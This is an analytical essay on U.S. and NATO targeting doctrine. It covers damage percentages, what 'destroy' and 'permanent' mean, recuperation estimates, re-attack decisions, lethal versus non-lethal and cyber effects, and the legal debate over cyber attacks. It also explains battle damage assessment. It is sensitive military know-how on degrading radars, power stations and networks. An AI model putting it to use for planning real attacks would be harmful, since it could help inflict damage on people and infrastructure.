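The U.S. Army's current dictionary keeps the 30 per cent figure for destruction, but its 2023 targeting manual lists the effects without percentages. The Army's 2010 manual instead required the commander whom the artillery was supporting to specify any percentages for destroying or neutralizing a unit. This rule is better because that commander knows what the enemy unit must be prevented from doing.

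A percentage of this kind is the share of a unit's people or equipment that an attack kills, injures or damages. The closest formal measure is "fractional damage", the *average* fraction of an area target's elements that an attack puts out of action. The 2009 lexicon took it from the joint programme that produces data on munitions' effectiveness.

An average loss can mislead because actual losses vary around it. If ten launchers each have an independent 30 per cent chance of being hit, the average loss is three launchers, which meets the figure for destruction, but there is about a 38 per cent chance of losing fewer than three. In a real attack the hits would probably not be independent, since one badly placed salvo could miss every launcher, and the results would vary even more.

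For a single object, munitions specialists use a probability of damage instead. A 30 per cent probability for the radar means the attack has a three in ten chance of damaging it to the required degree, not that the radar will be 30 per cent damaged.

The percentage also ignores which elements are lost. Suppose the missile battery has ten vehicles: one radar, one command vehicle and eight launchers. Losing only the radar is a 10 per cent loss, which counts as neutralization, but the battery may be unable to detect aircraft until it gets another radar. Losing three launchers is a 30 per cent loss, which counts as destruction, but the battery can still detect aircraft and fire at them with its other five launchers.

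The percentage also does not show how long the effect will last, although the definitions pair 10 per cent with a short period and 30 per cent with a long one. Under the 2010 manual, a neutralized unit becomes effective again when someone replaces the casualties or repairs the damage. Recovery time depends on spare parts, fresh crews and open roads. A well-supplied battery might recover from losing three launchers sooner than a poorly supplied one recovers from losing its radar.

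The percentages in cyberspace doctrine avoid some of these problems because they measure lost capacity, whereas the artillery figures count lost parts. But capacity can be measured in different ways. An attack that halves the radar's range also cuts the area it covers by 75 per cent, because area depends on the square of the range. An order to degrade the radar by 50 per cent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what to measure.

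## How long the effect must last

The U.S. Army distinguishes "destroy" from "deny" by whether the damage to a function is permanent or temporary, but its targeting manual doesn't define "permanent". The word could plausibly mean that nobody can ever restore the target's function (the *strict reading*) or that nobody can restore it before the mission ends (the *mission reading*). If engineers need six weeks to repair a wrecked radar and the mission ends in four, the radar is destroyed only on the mission reading.

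### Support for each reading

Cyberspace doctrine gives the clearest support for the strict reading. NATO's *AJP-3.20* defines destroying an asset as denying access to it, or its operation, "completely and irreparably", with the greatest possible outage time and damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2019 instruction on combat assessment is just as strict about military equipment. It describes a destroyed tank or missile launcher as beyond repair, "possibly scrap".

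No public American or NATO manual appears to state outright, as a general rule, that destruction need only last as long as the mission. The closest is a sentence in the 2018 edition of *JP 3-12*, where destruction is "scoped according to the span of a conflict" because an enemy with enough time and resources can reconstitute many targets. That sentence applies only to attacks in cyberspace, and a conflict usually lasts longer than a mission. It may also be out of date, since there is a newer edition from 2022, the restricted one that DefenseScoop described.

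In their instruction on combat assessment, the Joint Chiefs tie destruction to the mission only for electronic data and computer systems. Because someone could restore these with enough time and effort, their destruction may be only "effectively permanent", judged by what the mission requires. For every kind of target, assessors recommend no further attack if the force has achieved its effect and the enemy will not restore the target during the campaign. That rule covers when to stop attacking and does not define "destroy".

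The mission reading is therefore an inference from nearby texts, though a reasonable one, because the strict reading would hardly ever apply. But the texts differ on whether the effect must last until the end of the mission, the campaign or the conflict. If a force attacks a radar to protect one raid, those end points could be an hour, six weeks and several years away.

The choice of reading can determine whether an attack requires a battle damage assessment. The 2019 instruction requires one when a cyberspace attack permanently destroys something. If the attack only disrupts something temporarily, the staff may write a separate report on temporary effects. If a mission lasts two weeks and an attack wipes a computer system that the enemy will need three weeks to restore, the assessment is compulsory under the mission reading but not under the strict one.

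### Function over time

A little notation makes the difference exact. Let f(t) be the fraction of the target's function that is left at time t, so that f(t) is 1 if the target works as well as it did before the attack and 0 if it does not work at all. The attack happens at time s and the mission ends at time T. (In the 2009 lexicon's formula for denial, s stood for scope. Here it is a moment in time.) The *mission period* is the time between the two, T − s. The two readings then require:

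- Strict reading: f(t) = 0 at every time from s onwards.
- Mission reading: f(t) = 0 at every time from s to T.

The *recuperation time* is the time the enemy needs to restore or replace the lost function. Since nobody knows it exactly, analysts estimate a minimum and a maximum. An assessor can be confident that the target will stay at zero for the whole mission if

minimum recuperation time ≥ T − s

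The minimum in this formula has to be the time until *any* of the function returns. An example from the Joint Chiefs shows why. An enemy needs 30 days to restore a target fully but only 3 to restore half its capacity, which might be enough for the enemy to carry on with its plans. The Joint Chiefs do not specify what happens before the third day, so we assume that the target has no function until then and stays at half capacity until day 30.

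| Mission period | Function during the mission | Mission reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | None | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
| 10 days | None for 3 days, then half for 7 | Not destroyed | Not destroyed |

Over the ten-day mission, the target still does three and a half days' worth of its normal work. If it is a power station, that may supply all the electricity a headquarters needs. An analyst who compared only the 30-day figure with the length of the mission would wrongly conclude that the enemy had lost the target for the whole mission.

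The assumption about the first three days matters too. If capacity came back steadily from the moment of the attack and reached half on day 3, the target would be at a third of its capacity on day 2, so it would not count as destroyed even for the two-day mission.

Requiring exactly zero output can be too strict. A power station that recovers 2 per cent of its output is no longer destroyed on either reading, although the headquarters may still have no power. A commander who cares about the headquarters would do better to order that the station's output stay below some level until the crossing ends.

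Keeping f(t) at zero until T is also not enough to destroy a target. If a force jams a radar throughout a two-hour mission, the radar detects nothing from s to T, but most definitions of "destroy" also require that the target need repair or rebuilding. Without that condition, destroying a target under the mission reading would be the same as denying it for the length of the mission.

Cyberspace attacks are harder to classify. NATO notes that an attacker can design an effect to be reversible, and can sometimes decide after launching the attack whether to reverse it. If an attacker encrypts a radar's software and keeps the key, the crew cannot use the radar. Without a backup copy, they may not be able to use it before T, but the attacker could restore it in minutes. While the attacker holds the key, "disrupt", in its cyberspace sense of a complete but temporary loss, seems the better word.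 If the attacker deletes the key, "destroy" becomes much more plausible, even though the deletion does not physically change the radar.

### Targets with several parts

Most targets have several critical elements, and each takes a different time to repair. The Joint Chiefs have analysts estimate the recuperation time of each element and then combine the estimates according to how the elements work together. If the target needs all of them, its recuperation time is the longest of theirs. If any one of them is enough, it may be the shortest:

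- All needed: R = max(R₁, R₂, ..., Rₙ)
- Any one enough: R = min(R₁, R₂, ..., Rₙ)

A radar needs its antenna, signal processor and power supply. If these take 5, 12 and 1 days to repair, the radar works again on day 12. It can send reports to a missile battery over any of three data links, which take 2, 6 and 9 days to repair, so one link works again on day 2. The battery needs both the radar and a link, so it receives no reports until day 12. An undamaged part has a recuperation time of zero, which is why one intact backup generator can keep a building's power on.

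The rule for interchangeable parts includes the word "may" because restoring one of them often restores only part of the function. If a power station's four identical generators take 4, 10, 20 and 40 days to repair, the station produces a quarter of its power from day 4 and all of it from day 40. So f(t) rises above zero after the shortest repair time and returns to 1 after the longest.

Both formulas also assume that the enemy can repair everything at the same time. If a single team has to repair the radar's power supply, antenna and processor one after another, the work takes 18 days instead of 12.

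Since each estimate is a range, analysts can apply the rule to both ends. If the antenna will take 2 to 6 days and the processor 4 to 5, a radar that needs both will take 4 to 6.

For buildings, bunkers and generator halls, the Joint Chiefs want two recuperation times, one for the structure and one for the critical elements inside. A headquarters might get new radios within a day but wait a year for a new roof. If its function is to command troops, f(t) starts to rise when the radios are replaced.

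### Why recuperation is a forecast

An assessor who estimates a recuperation time is predicting what the enemy will do. The damage matters, but so do the labour, materials and transport available for repairs. The Joint Chiefs regard national and local priorities, workload, equipment and resources as the most influential factors, and they offer a rough guide:

| Recuperation | Conditions |
|---|---|
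| Short | The target has priority, repair teams have little other work, and equipment and resources are available. |
| Normal | The target has priority and the means are available, but repair teams have a lot of other work. |
| Drawn-out | Repair teams have a lot of other work and lack equipment and resources. |

The guide has no row for a target that the enemy could easily repair but does not care about. This gap matters because the Joint Chiefs acknowledge that priorities are difficult to determine. An enemy might leave a radar unrepaired for months, then fix it in two days when an attack seems likely. An assessor who inferred a long recuperation time from those months would be badly wrong.

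A repair team's workload depends partly on what else the attacker has damaged. A team that could repair one bridge in a week may need two months to reach it if there are ten others to repair first. Identical bridges with identical damage can therefore have very different recuperation times, and an attack on one target can change the estimate for another.

Spare parts can greatly shorten the time that damage lasts. The Joint Chiefs class a pontoon bridge, which rests on floats, as physically destroyed once an attack sinks two or more adjacent sections. But they warn that an enemy with spare sections might repair it before analysts have finished their assessment. They give a similar warning about rail yards, where new rails and repair crews may already be on hand. Recovery of electronic data depends heavily on backups and network connections.

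Analysts can start from a Defense Intelligence Agency guide that estimates recuperation times for the critical elements of fixed facilities. The guide does not break these times down by country, so analysts have to adjust them for the particular enemy's ability to rebuild.

These are good reasons to give a range, but the Joint Chiefs describe its two ends differently. The minimum is the fastest possible recovery, while the maximum is a *realistic* one, so recovery could take longer than the maximum. If a radar's range is 4 to 6 days, it should stay out of action throughout a three-day mission. It might or might not return during a five-day mission, and it will probably be working before the end of a ten-day one. A staff that sends aircraft past the radar on day 5 is assuming that the enemy won't repair it as fast as possible.

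The end of the mission is also uncertain. If bad weather delays a river crossing by two days, the mission ends later, and a recuperation time that was long enough may become too short. On the mission reading, "destroyed" is therefore a prediction until the mission ends, when someone can check it. On the strict reading, a repair can prove the claim false, but nobody can ever fully confirm it.

### Whether to attack again

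Recuperation matters most when a staff has to decide whether to attack the target again. Under the Joint Chiefs' instruction, intelligence staff make a re-attack recommendation, operations staff agree to it or not, and the commander decides. There are four possible recommendations:

- *No re-attack*: the force has achieved its effect, and the enemy will not recuperate the target during the campaign.
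- *Immediate re-attack*: the force has not achieved its effect, and the target is important enough to need more resources within the current cycle of operations.
- *Deliberate re-attack*: the force has not achieved its effect, and the target warrants another attack through the normal planning cycle.
- *Future consideration*: the force has achieved its effect, but the enemy may recuperate the target enough to make another attack necessary during the campaign. Analysts tie this recommendation to the recuperation time of the element that the force attacked.

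The target that regains half its capacity in three days is an example of future consideration. If the mission lasts two days within a ten-day campaign, the force has achieved its effect for the mission, but the staff should look at the target again around day 3. They might still leave it alone if half capacity is too little to hinder the campaign.

The four options do not cover every case. The Joint Chiefs list several reasons not to attack again even if the first attack failed. The force may have lost surprise, new enemy forces may have made the area too dangerous, or events may have made the target irrelevant. But "no re-attack" requires that the force has achieved its effect, so none of the four options fits when a staff wants to leave alone a radar that still works but no longer matters.

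The Joint Chiefs also tell staffs to use only the force needed to achieve the commander's objectives. They state that recommending another attack because ordnance is available, or "to achieve a sense of target destruction" instead of the desired effect, violates the law of war. They do not explain why, but the reasoning is presumably that once an attack has achieved the desired effect, further destruction brings no military advantage. The Chairman's instruction cannot settle international law, but American staffs who use it have to follow it. They also have a practical reason to do so, since every unnecessary attack puts aircrews at risk.

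How much this rule forbids depends on the meaning of "permanent". Suppose a force is ordered to destroy a bridge. The first attack drops two spans, the enemy needs at least eight months to replace them, and the campaign will end within two. On the mission reading, the force has achieved the effect, and bombing the remaining piers to make the bridge look more thoroughly destroyed would break the rule. On the strict reading, the enemy can still rebuild the bridge, so a staff could claim that the force had not yet achieved the effect and recommend attack after attack. The best argument for the mission reading is that it gives the legal limit some force. It also matches the test for "no re-attack", which covers only recovery during the campaign.

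### One wreck, two verdicts

The mission reading awkwardly makes a target's status depend on the length of the operation. A radar that will be out of action for 20 days counts as destroyed for a 10-day operation. If the commander extends the operation to 30 days, the radar no longer counts as destroyed, even though its condition has not changed. Two staffs can also classify the same radar differently on the same day if one is planning a week of air raids and the other a two-month blockade.

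The same radar can, without contradiction, count as destroyed for the raids but not for the blockade, as long as everyone says which operation they mean. Similarly, the same bridge can be strong enough for a car but too weak for a tank.

People leave out the duration when they report a target as destroyed. An officer copies "destroyed" into a summary, someone else copies the summary, and a month later a pilot's map marks a radar as destroyed even though it has been working since day 20. The strict reading, which counts a target as destroyed only if nobody can ever restore it, avoids this mistake because the label stays true. That makes it safer for a lasting record, such as a count of the enemy's remaining tanks.

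The Joint Chiefs' reporting format is a better solution than choosing one reading for every purpose. It divides an assessment of functional damage into three parts: the level of damage, the range of recuperation times, and whether the force achieved its task. In their sample, an airfield has severe functional damage and a recuperation time of 1 to 24 hours, and the force has not achieved its task. Only the last part depends on the mission, because analysts judge it by comparing the damage and recuperation times with what the planners wanted.

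A "functionally destroyed" target is unusable for its original purpose until someone repairs or replaces its critical elements, which could take a day or a year. The category therefore fits neither reading of "permanent". Such a target still needs a recuperation estimate, because only the estimate indicates how long the loss will last.

With this format, both staffs could use the same report, which would give the radar's function as zero and its recuperation time as 20 to 35 days. The staff planning the raids would mark its task as achieved and the staff planning the blockade would not, but they would agree on the radar's condition. A staff ordered to keep the radar from working again before 1 June could compare that date with the estimated recuperation time.

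## Lethal and non-lethal effects

A bomb can put a radar out of action for three weeks, and so can erasing its software. American doctrine classifies such attacks as "lethal" or "nonlethal", and the label can determine which scale an assessor uses to describe the result. Yet joint doctrine has used both words for years without formally defining them.

### Words without definitions

In doctrine updated in November 2016, the U.S. Air Force acknowledged that joint doctrine recognized the words "lethal" and "nonlethal" but did not define them. The Air Force thought the ordinary dictionary definitions were good enough. *Integrating Lethal and Nonlethal Effects* (Salas, 2017) quotes the Air Force doctrine at length.

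According to the Air Force, the words came to cover so much because they replaced two broader informal terms. People in the military were using "kinetic" for actions that destroy targets and "nonkinetic" for actions that do not. To avoid confusion, joint doctrine replaced both words with "lethal" and "nonlethal".

This created a new confusion about what "lethal" means. In ordinary English, a lethal effect kills someone, so a bomb that wrecks an unmanned radio mast and kills nobody has a non-lethal effect. But if "lethal" is just a new word for "kinetic", the same strike is lethal because it destroyed its target.

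The gap remained in November 2021, when that month's edition of the Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) had no entry for "lethal". The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home* lists a newer edition from December 2025, so the 2021 edition cannot show whether the gap still exists. The armed services have defined some narrower terms. The Air Land Sea Space Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for the Employment of Nonlethal Weapons* (2025) opens with definitions of "nonlethal capabilities" and "nonlethal weapons", but its list of key terms does not include "lethal" or "nonlethal" alone.

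Without a definition, "nonlethal" can cover very different actions. West and Duffy's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology* proposes a single process for dealing with enemies, neutral parties and friends. Staffs could seek lethal or non-lethal effects on enemies, but only non-lethal effects on everybody else, through means such as meetings with local leaders. Talking with a friendly mayor and ruining an enemy's air defence computers would then both count as non-lethal.

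### Death, force and recovery

Much of the confusion comes from running together whether an attack kills people, how it produces its effect, and whether the target can recover.

USSTRATCOM separated the first two in its 2009 lexicon for cyber warfare, where the compilers complained that people treated "kinetic" and "lethal" as synonyms. They called a weapon or effect *lethal* if someone intends it to cause death or permanent injury. They called it *kinetic* if it works through motion or energy acting on material bodies. They then gave an example of each combination:

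- A Mk 84 bomb is lethal and kinetic.
- The Active Denial System, which drives people away with a beam of energy that heats the skin, is kinetic but non-lethal.
- Poison in an enemy's water supply is lethal but non-kinetic. (The law of war forbids it.)
- Software that attacks a computer network is neither lethal nor kinetic.

Defining lethality by intention has the odd result that a death accidentally caused by a rubber bullet counts as a non-lethal effect. It makes sense to classify weapons by intention, because they need a label before anyone fires them, but it would be better to classify effects by what happened.

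The Pentagon's policy on non-lethal weapons defines reversible effects by the ability to return a target to its pre-attack functionality, usually measured by the time and effort required. Reversibility is therefore a matter of degree, since a jammed radio recovers in seconds while a broken bridge takes months to restore.

The three distinctions come apart in both directions:

| Example | Does it kill? | Is it kinetic? | Can the target recover its function? |
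|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb wrecks an unmanned radar beyond repair. | No | Yes | No |
| Bombs landing nearby keep a missile crew in its shelter for 20 minutes but hurt nobody. | No | Yes | Yes, within minutes |
| A cyber operation makes a generator run too fast until it breaks apart. | No | No | Only with a new generator |
| An attacker erases the only copy of a radar's software. | No | No | Only if someone can rewrite it |
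| Poison kills a radar's crew, and a new crew arrives the next morning. | Yes | No | Yes, the next day |

In the last example, the loss of function is reversible even though the deaths are not, because the function is the radar site's. If the target were one particular officer, the loss would be permanent.

The attack on the generator is hard to classify as kinetic or nonkinetic because the generator's own moving parts tear it apart. The Air Force defines an action as nonkinetic if it makes no *direct* use of the force or energy of moving objects or directed energy. The attack fits this definition because the attacker sent only instructions, which caused the physical damage.

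Jamming is harder to classify. USSTRATCOM counts broadband jamming, which floods a wide range of frequencies with noise, as kinetic warfare because it works through radio energy. Salas lists electronic attack from aircraft among nonkinetic capabilities, a few lines after quoting the Air Force's definitions. The article uses "nonkinetic" to mean affecting a target without physically destroying it, which is close to the informal sense that joint doctrine had tried to get rid of. A planner who reads that an attack will be "nonkinetic" therefore cannot tell whether it might involve jamming or cause physical damage.

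### The policy on non-lethal weapons

The Department of Defense directive *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (2013, amended 2018) defines non-lethal weapons as weapons, devices and munitions explicitly designed and mainly used to incapacitate people or materiel immediately, while minimizing deaths, permanent injuries and undesired damage to property. To incapacitate a target is to disable, inhibit or degrade one or more of its functions so that it becomes ineffective.

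The department says conventional weapons destroy their targets mainly through blast, penetration and fragmentation, whereas non-lethal weapons use "means other than gross physical destruction to prevent the target from functioning". A shell can stop a vehicle at a checkpoint by wrecking it, while a strip of spikes can stop it by puncturing only the tyres. The directive does not define "gross", but the word presumably allows for damage as minor as a flat tyre.

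The department intends non-lethal weapons to make deaths and serious injuries less likely, but states that they are not intended to remove the risk entirely. It also intends their effects to be "relatively reversible". The 2025 manual from the Air Land Sea Space Application Center attributes its definition to the same directive but inserts "temporarily" before "incapacitate". This makes temporary incapacitation part of what a non-lethal weapon must be designed to do, whereas the department states reversibility as an intention.

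The policy leaves out much of what targeting staffs mean by "nonlethal". It excludes jamming, and also cyber and information operations, even though the latter two may incapacitate a target without much damage. A cyber unit that blacks out a headquarters without hurting anyone is therefore using a non-lethal means in the everyday sense, but not a non-lethal weapon under the policy. The policy's expectation of reversible effects does not extend to cyber operations, so a commander who approves a "nonlethal" cyber operation cannot rely on the policy to assume that the enemy's civilians will get their electricity back the next week.

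### Assessing an attack that leaves no damage

After a bomb hits a target, analysts estimate the physical damage to the part attacked. When an attack causes no physical damage, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2019 instruction on combat assessment calls for a *change assessment* instead. The change can be in the target's condition, behaviour or freedom to act.

The basic levels are no change, changed, destroyed and unknown. Analysts rate their confidence in the level they choose as "confirmed" (at least 95 per cent), "probable" (50 to 94 per cent) or "possible" (below 50 per cent). They use the same confidence bands for physical damage.

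Non-lethal effects leave different evidence from lethal ones. If a force jams the radio link between a headquarters and its battalions, a photograph of the headquarters would show nothing unusual. The Joint Chiefs note that most measurable changes may occur outside the target, so analysts need to decide in advance where to look. They might watch for battalions that stop moving, messengers on the roads, or a sudden increase in traffic on another radio network. They also need a sensor in the right place at the right time. The Joint Chiefs warn that analysts can miss a critical sign if they do not know enough about the target or use the wrong means of collecting intelligence.

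Even a clear sign may have another explanation. The battalions may have stopped because of an order they received the day before. Analysts can rule out some of these explanations if they know how the battalions normally behave, so good change assessment has to start before the attack.

Analysts must then work out what the change did to the target's function. Because the standard definitions of functional damage may not apply to non-lethal attacks, the Joint Chiefs provide three others:

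| Level | What has happened to the target | What the analyst must also estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded | It has lost part of its capability but still operates at a reduced level. | Remaining capacity, and how long the loss will last |
| Disrupted | It has temporarily lost all of the capability it needs for the function. | How long the loss will last |
| Manipulated | The attacker has deceived or distorted it. | How long the effect will last |

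"Manipulated" covers a result that can't be measured as lost capacity. If an attacker makes false aircraft appear on a radar's display, the radar may be working at full capacity while its crew aims missiles at empty sky. The crew may not notice the manipulation, although they would soon notice if the radar stopped working. USSTRATCOM treats denial and manipulation as the two main effects of cyber attack. Denial stops an enemy from using its own resources, while manipulation uses those resources for the attacker's purposes.

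The functional list for non-lethal attacks has no level for a complete and permanent loss. An analyst can record at the first stage that an attack destroyed some data, but the highest level on the functional list is "disrupted", which is temporary. The instruction says only that the standard definitions "may not apply", so the analyst could still choose "functionally destroyed" from them. But that definition requires damage to a critical element, and a change assessment starts from the absence of physical damage.

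The scale for online identities, which the Joint Chiefs call virtual personas, also has no level for permanent loss. Its levels are no change, manipulated, degraded and disrupted. If an attacker permanently deletes an account that an enemy uses to recruit fighters, the nearest level is "disrupted", which requires a specified period. The omission may be deliberate, since the owner can often open another account within minutes.

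The heading of the functional list is also misleading. In the earlier example, a missile crew spends 20 minutes in its shelter while bombs land nearby. The attack used lethal weapons, so the standard definitions seem to apply, and analysts using them would record "no functional damage" because no critical element was damaged. The list for non-lethal attacks has the correct term, "disrupted". The standard definitions fail here because the attack caused no physical damage; the lethality of the weapons is irrelevant. A heading such as "attacks without physical damage" would lead analysts to the right list without a definition of "nonlethal".

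A report that gives a percentage should state whether it is what the target has lost or what it has left, because military definitions differ. For electronic data and computer systems, the Joint Chiefs of Staff define "degraded" as reduced *to* a percentage of capacity, such as 45 per cent, and "disrupted" as reduced *by* 100 per cent. Read literally, a system degraded to 45 per cent has lost 55 per cent of its capacity. In joint cyberspace doctrine, the percentage is the share lost, so the same figure would mean a loss of 45 per cent.

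### When a cyber assessment is compulsory

The Joint Chiefs of Staff require a battle damage assessment for permanent cyber effects, which means damaging or permanently manipulating a target as well as destroying it. A report is optional for temporary effects, which means degrading, disrupting or temporarily manipulating a target. The same rule applies to offensive operations and to defensive ones that strike back at an attacker. Information operations that deny the enemy nothing need neither kind of report.

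Duration is a poor guide to importance, although it makes sense to put more effort into assessing permanent effects, because they change what the enemy will have next month. Assessment is compulsory when a cyber unit permanently wipes a supply depot's old invoices but optional when it blinds an air defence network for the two hours of a raid, even though the aircrews' lives may depend on whether the attack worked.

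The rule is also hard to apply when the result is uncertain. It is supposed to determine which effects are assessed, but someone has to assess an effect to find out whether it is permanent. Presumably staffs go by the effect they intended. If so, an operation that was meant to stop a generator temporarily but ruined it could go without a compulsory assessment unless somebody noticed the damage.

Salas argues that American forces cannot predict non-kinetic effects nearly as well as they can predict what a 500-pound bomb will do to a building, so commanders lack confidence in non-kinetic effects. Forces that often skip the optional reports on temporary effects will be slow to collect the evidence that would improve these predictions.

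### Can a non-lethal attack destroy?

A non-lethal attack can destroy a target if "non-lethal" means only that nobody dies, as the wrecked unmanned radar shows. Non-lethal weapons under Pentagon policy are not supposed to destroy their targets, because the department intends their effects to be reversible. It is harder to say whether an attack can destroy something without gross physical destruction, and the answer differs across three cases.

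**Erased data.** Suppose an attacker erases the database in which an air defence headquarters stores the positions and frequencies of its radars. If the headquarters has a backup that takes a day to load, the data is disrupted. If it has no backup and would need months to collect the information again, an analyst following the Joint Chiefs of Staff could count the data as destroyed for a campaign of a few weeks, because the Joint Chiefs judge whether such losses are permanent relative to the mission.

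The Joint Chiefs allow analysts to treat an attack on data as either physical damage or change, because manipulating data "has a certain physicality". The choice should not affect the assessment, since the headquarters loses the same information either way. Losing the data does not necessarily destroy the headquarters itself, since its officers may remember where the radars are or telephone the sites and ask.

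A jammed radio, like a jammed radar, is not destroyed, because it needs no repair. An analyst would call it disrupted if no messages get through and degraded if some do. If the jammer were powerful enough to burn out the receiver, the analyst would have to assess the radio as physically damaged. Calling the jamming "kinetic" does not help, because the assessment depends on what the radio energy does to the set.

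Suppose a cyber operation overloads a transformer until its windings burn out. No one is hurt and nothing explodes, but the transformer will never work again. Although the means was non-kinetic, the damage is physical, so change assessment does not apply. Under the Joint Chiefs' definitions, though, a transformer that is blackened by fire but structurally intact is only "damaged". To count as "destroyed", it must look torn apart or extensively distorted.

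A transformer can therefore be a total loss to its owner without counting as physically destroyed on the official scale. It could still be rated "functionally destroyed", since nobody can use it until someone replaces the burnt-out parts. The effect on the power station also depends on how much power its customers need and whether engineers can route electricity around the fault.

An attack can destroy data or put a machine permanently out of use without gross physical destruction. Whether an analyst reports the target as "destroyed" depends partly on the result and partly on which scale the analyst uses.

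### The legal dispute

Lawyers disagree about whether a cyber operation that stops something from working, but does it no physical harm, has caused *damage*. The answer helps decide whether the operation is legally an "attack". Much of the law that protects civilians in war applies specifically to attacks. A force must not direct an attack at civilian objects, must not launch one that it expects to cause excessive civilian harm, and must take precautions beforehand. If switching off a town's electricity by computer is not an attack, those rules may not prohibit it, although other protections, such as those for hospitals, still apply.

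Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Lawyers generally agree that an operation with violent consequences is an attack even if the means are not violent, such as a cyber operation that opens a dam and floods a valley. They disagree about whether an operation is an attack if it only makes something stop working.

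The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is a study of cyber operations and international law by independent experts whom a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia brought together. The experts defined a cyber attack as an operation that one can reasonably expect to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. They then split over loss of function:

- Some held that it is not damage at all.
- Most held that it is damage if someone has to replace physical components to restore the function.
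- Those in the majority disagreed among themselves about a system that needs only a fresh installation of its operating software.
- A few went further and held that an object's loss of usability is itself the damage, however the attacker caused it.

The majority's test is easy to apply to the burnt-out transformer, which needs new parts, but it is less convincing for computers. One attack may leave a control system needing a cheap new circuit board, while another leaves a system needing three months of reprogramming. Only the first clearly meets the test, although the second does more harm to the people who rely on the system.

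The International Committee of the Red Cross takes the broader view that an operation designed to disable a computer or network during an armed conflict is an attack, whether the means are kinetic or cyber. It argues mainly from the purpose of the law. If only physical damage counted, a force could shut down civilian electricity, banking or communications without observing the rules on attacks. The committee does not count every interference as an attack, and it notes that states have not traditionally regarded jamming radio or television broadcasts as one.

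Supporters of this view also cite another article of the 1977 treaty. Under that article, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its "total or partial destruction, capture or neutralization" offers a definite military advantage. They argue that because the article lists "neutralization" separately from "destruction", the drafters must have accepted that an attack can disable an object without destroying it.

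This phrase fits well with how targeting doctrine treats function, but it is weaker evidence about the meaning of "attack" than the Red Cross's argument from the purpose of the law. The article describes which objects a force may attack and does not define an attack. A force can neutralize a stretch of ground with mines or artillery, which are plainly violent. The phrase also includes "capture", and soldiers who walk into an undefended radar station have captured it without attacking anything. Under the treaty, disabling an object can therefore have military value, but it does not follow that every way of disabling one is an attack.

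States have taken both sides. In 2019, France's defence ministry counted an operation as an attack if the targeted equipment no longer provides its intended service, even temporarily. A temporary or reversible effect counts only if the adversary has to act to restore the system, such as by repairing equipment or reinstalling a network. Jamming a radio would probably not count, since the radio recovers by itself. Germany stated in 2021 that an attack need not cause physical damage comparable to that of conventional weapons, although merely breaking into a network and copying data is not enough. Costa Rica took one of the broadest positions in 2023, counting operations that disable a system's functionality whether or not the effect is reversible.

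Israel rejects this approach. In a speech in December 2020, its deputy attorney general, Roy Schöndorf, said that an operation against an object is an attack only if the force carrying it out expects it to cause physical damage, and that loss of functionality alone is insufficient. He reasoned that states have never treated electronic warfare, psychological warfare or economic sanctions as attacks in themselves, though all of these can do serious harm. Israel still counts indirect physical damage, as when cutting the power at a military airfield can be expected to make an aircraft crash.

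Other states are harder to classify. New Zealand's 2020 statement includes loss of functionality, but only where it is equivalent to the result of a kinetic attack. The American Defense Department's law of war manual gives only mild examples of what it does not consider an attack, such as a minor and brief interruption of internet service, which leaves room for disagreement about a long interruption.

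The dispute makes little difference to two of the three test cases. The burnt-out transformer involves physical damage on almost any view, and few states would call ordinary jamming an attack. The positions diverge most on erased data. A majority of the Tallinn experts did not regard data as an "object" in the legal sense, so erasing it would matter only through its effect on people or equipment. An American analyst could correctly report the headquarters' database as "destroyed" after an operation that Israel would not legally consider an attack.

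An operation can also count as an attack in law without damaging its target, because the legal test depends on what a force expects beforehand, while a damage assessment depends on what happened. A bomb that misses a radar by a kilometre is still an attack, even though the radar keeps working.

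## How physical damage is told apart from loss of function

After an attack, American analysts judge the physical damage to a target's parts separately from the loss of its function. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out this method in their 2019 instruction on combat assessment. "Destroyed" is one of the method's levels of physical damage, so a report can correctly call a target destroyed before anyone knows whether it has stopped working.

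### Three phases

Battle damage assessment has three phases. Phase 1 covers physical damage to the target elements, phase 2 covers the function of the whole target, and phase 3 covers the target system.

Suppose a force bombs the generator hall of a power station. In phase 1, an analyst examines each point of impact, decides whether the weapon hit or missed, and then judges the damage to the hall as a whole. The evidence may be cockpit video, the aircrew's report or a satellite image, and a single source is often enough. This makes phase 1 fast but easy to mislead. The enemy may disguise the damage or exaggerate it, and a weapon that bursts in the air can damage a target without visibly changing it. (If the attack was not meant to cause physical damage, analysts look for other changes instead.)

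In phase 2, analysts estimate how much of the station's function is left, how long recovery will take, and whether the force has achieved its task. They use every available source because a picture of the roof isn't enough to judge this. The Joint Chiefs suggest looking for signs both at the station and away from it. Electric lights may be out, a headquarters that depends on the station may be running its backup generators, local news outlets may be reporting power cuts, and crews may be repairing the station. These signs can appear gradually, in several places, or only briefly, which is one reason phase 2 can take longer.

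Analysts also have to use the visible damage to infer the condition of parts they can't see. They consider where the critical elements are inside the building, how large the weapon's effects were compared with those elements, and whether the elements are sturdier than the surrounding structure.

National intelligence agencies usually carry out Phase 3, combining the reports on many targets with other intelligence about the system. They have to wait for those reports and for indirect effects to appear. They also have to do more than add up losses. If three of a country's ten power stations stop, customers may notice nothing because the other seven have spare capacity, or a whole region may lose power because only those three served it.

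The phases can overlap, and analysts often cover the first two in one report. The Joint Chiefs warn that an early judgement about function may be less reliable because it rests on little intelligence. They also want assessment to continue after the fighting ends, when engineers, intelligence analysts and targeting officers can visit the sites and compare the real damage with the reports.

### Levels of confidence

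Analysts rate their confidence in each physical damage assessment using the same three levels as for change assessments. A "confirmed" assessment (at least 95 per cent confidence) involves no inference, a "probable" one (50 to 94 per cent) involves little, and a "possible" one (below 50 per cent) involves a good deal.

"Possible" is the easiest of these terms to misread. An analyst who reports a generator as "possible destroyed" is less than 50 per cent confident that it is destroyed, and that confidence could be 45 per cent or 5 per cent.

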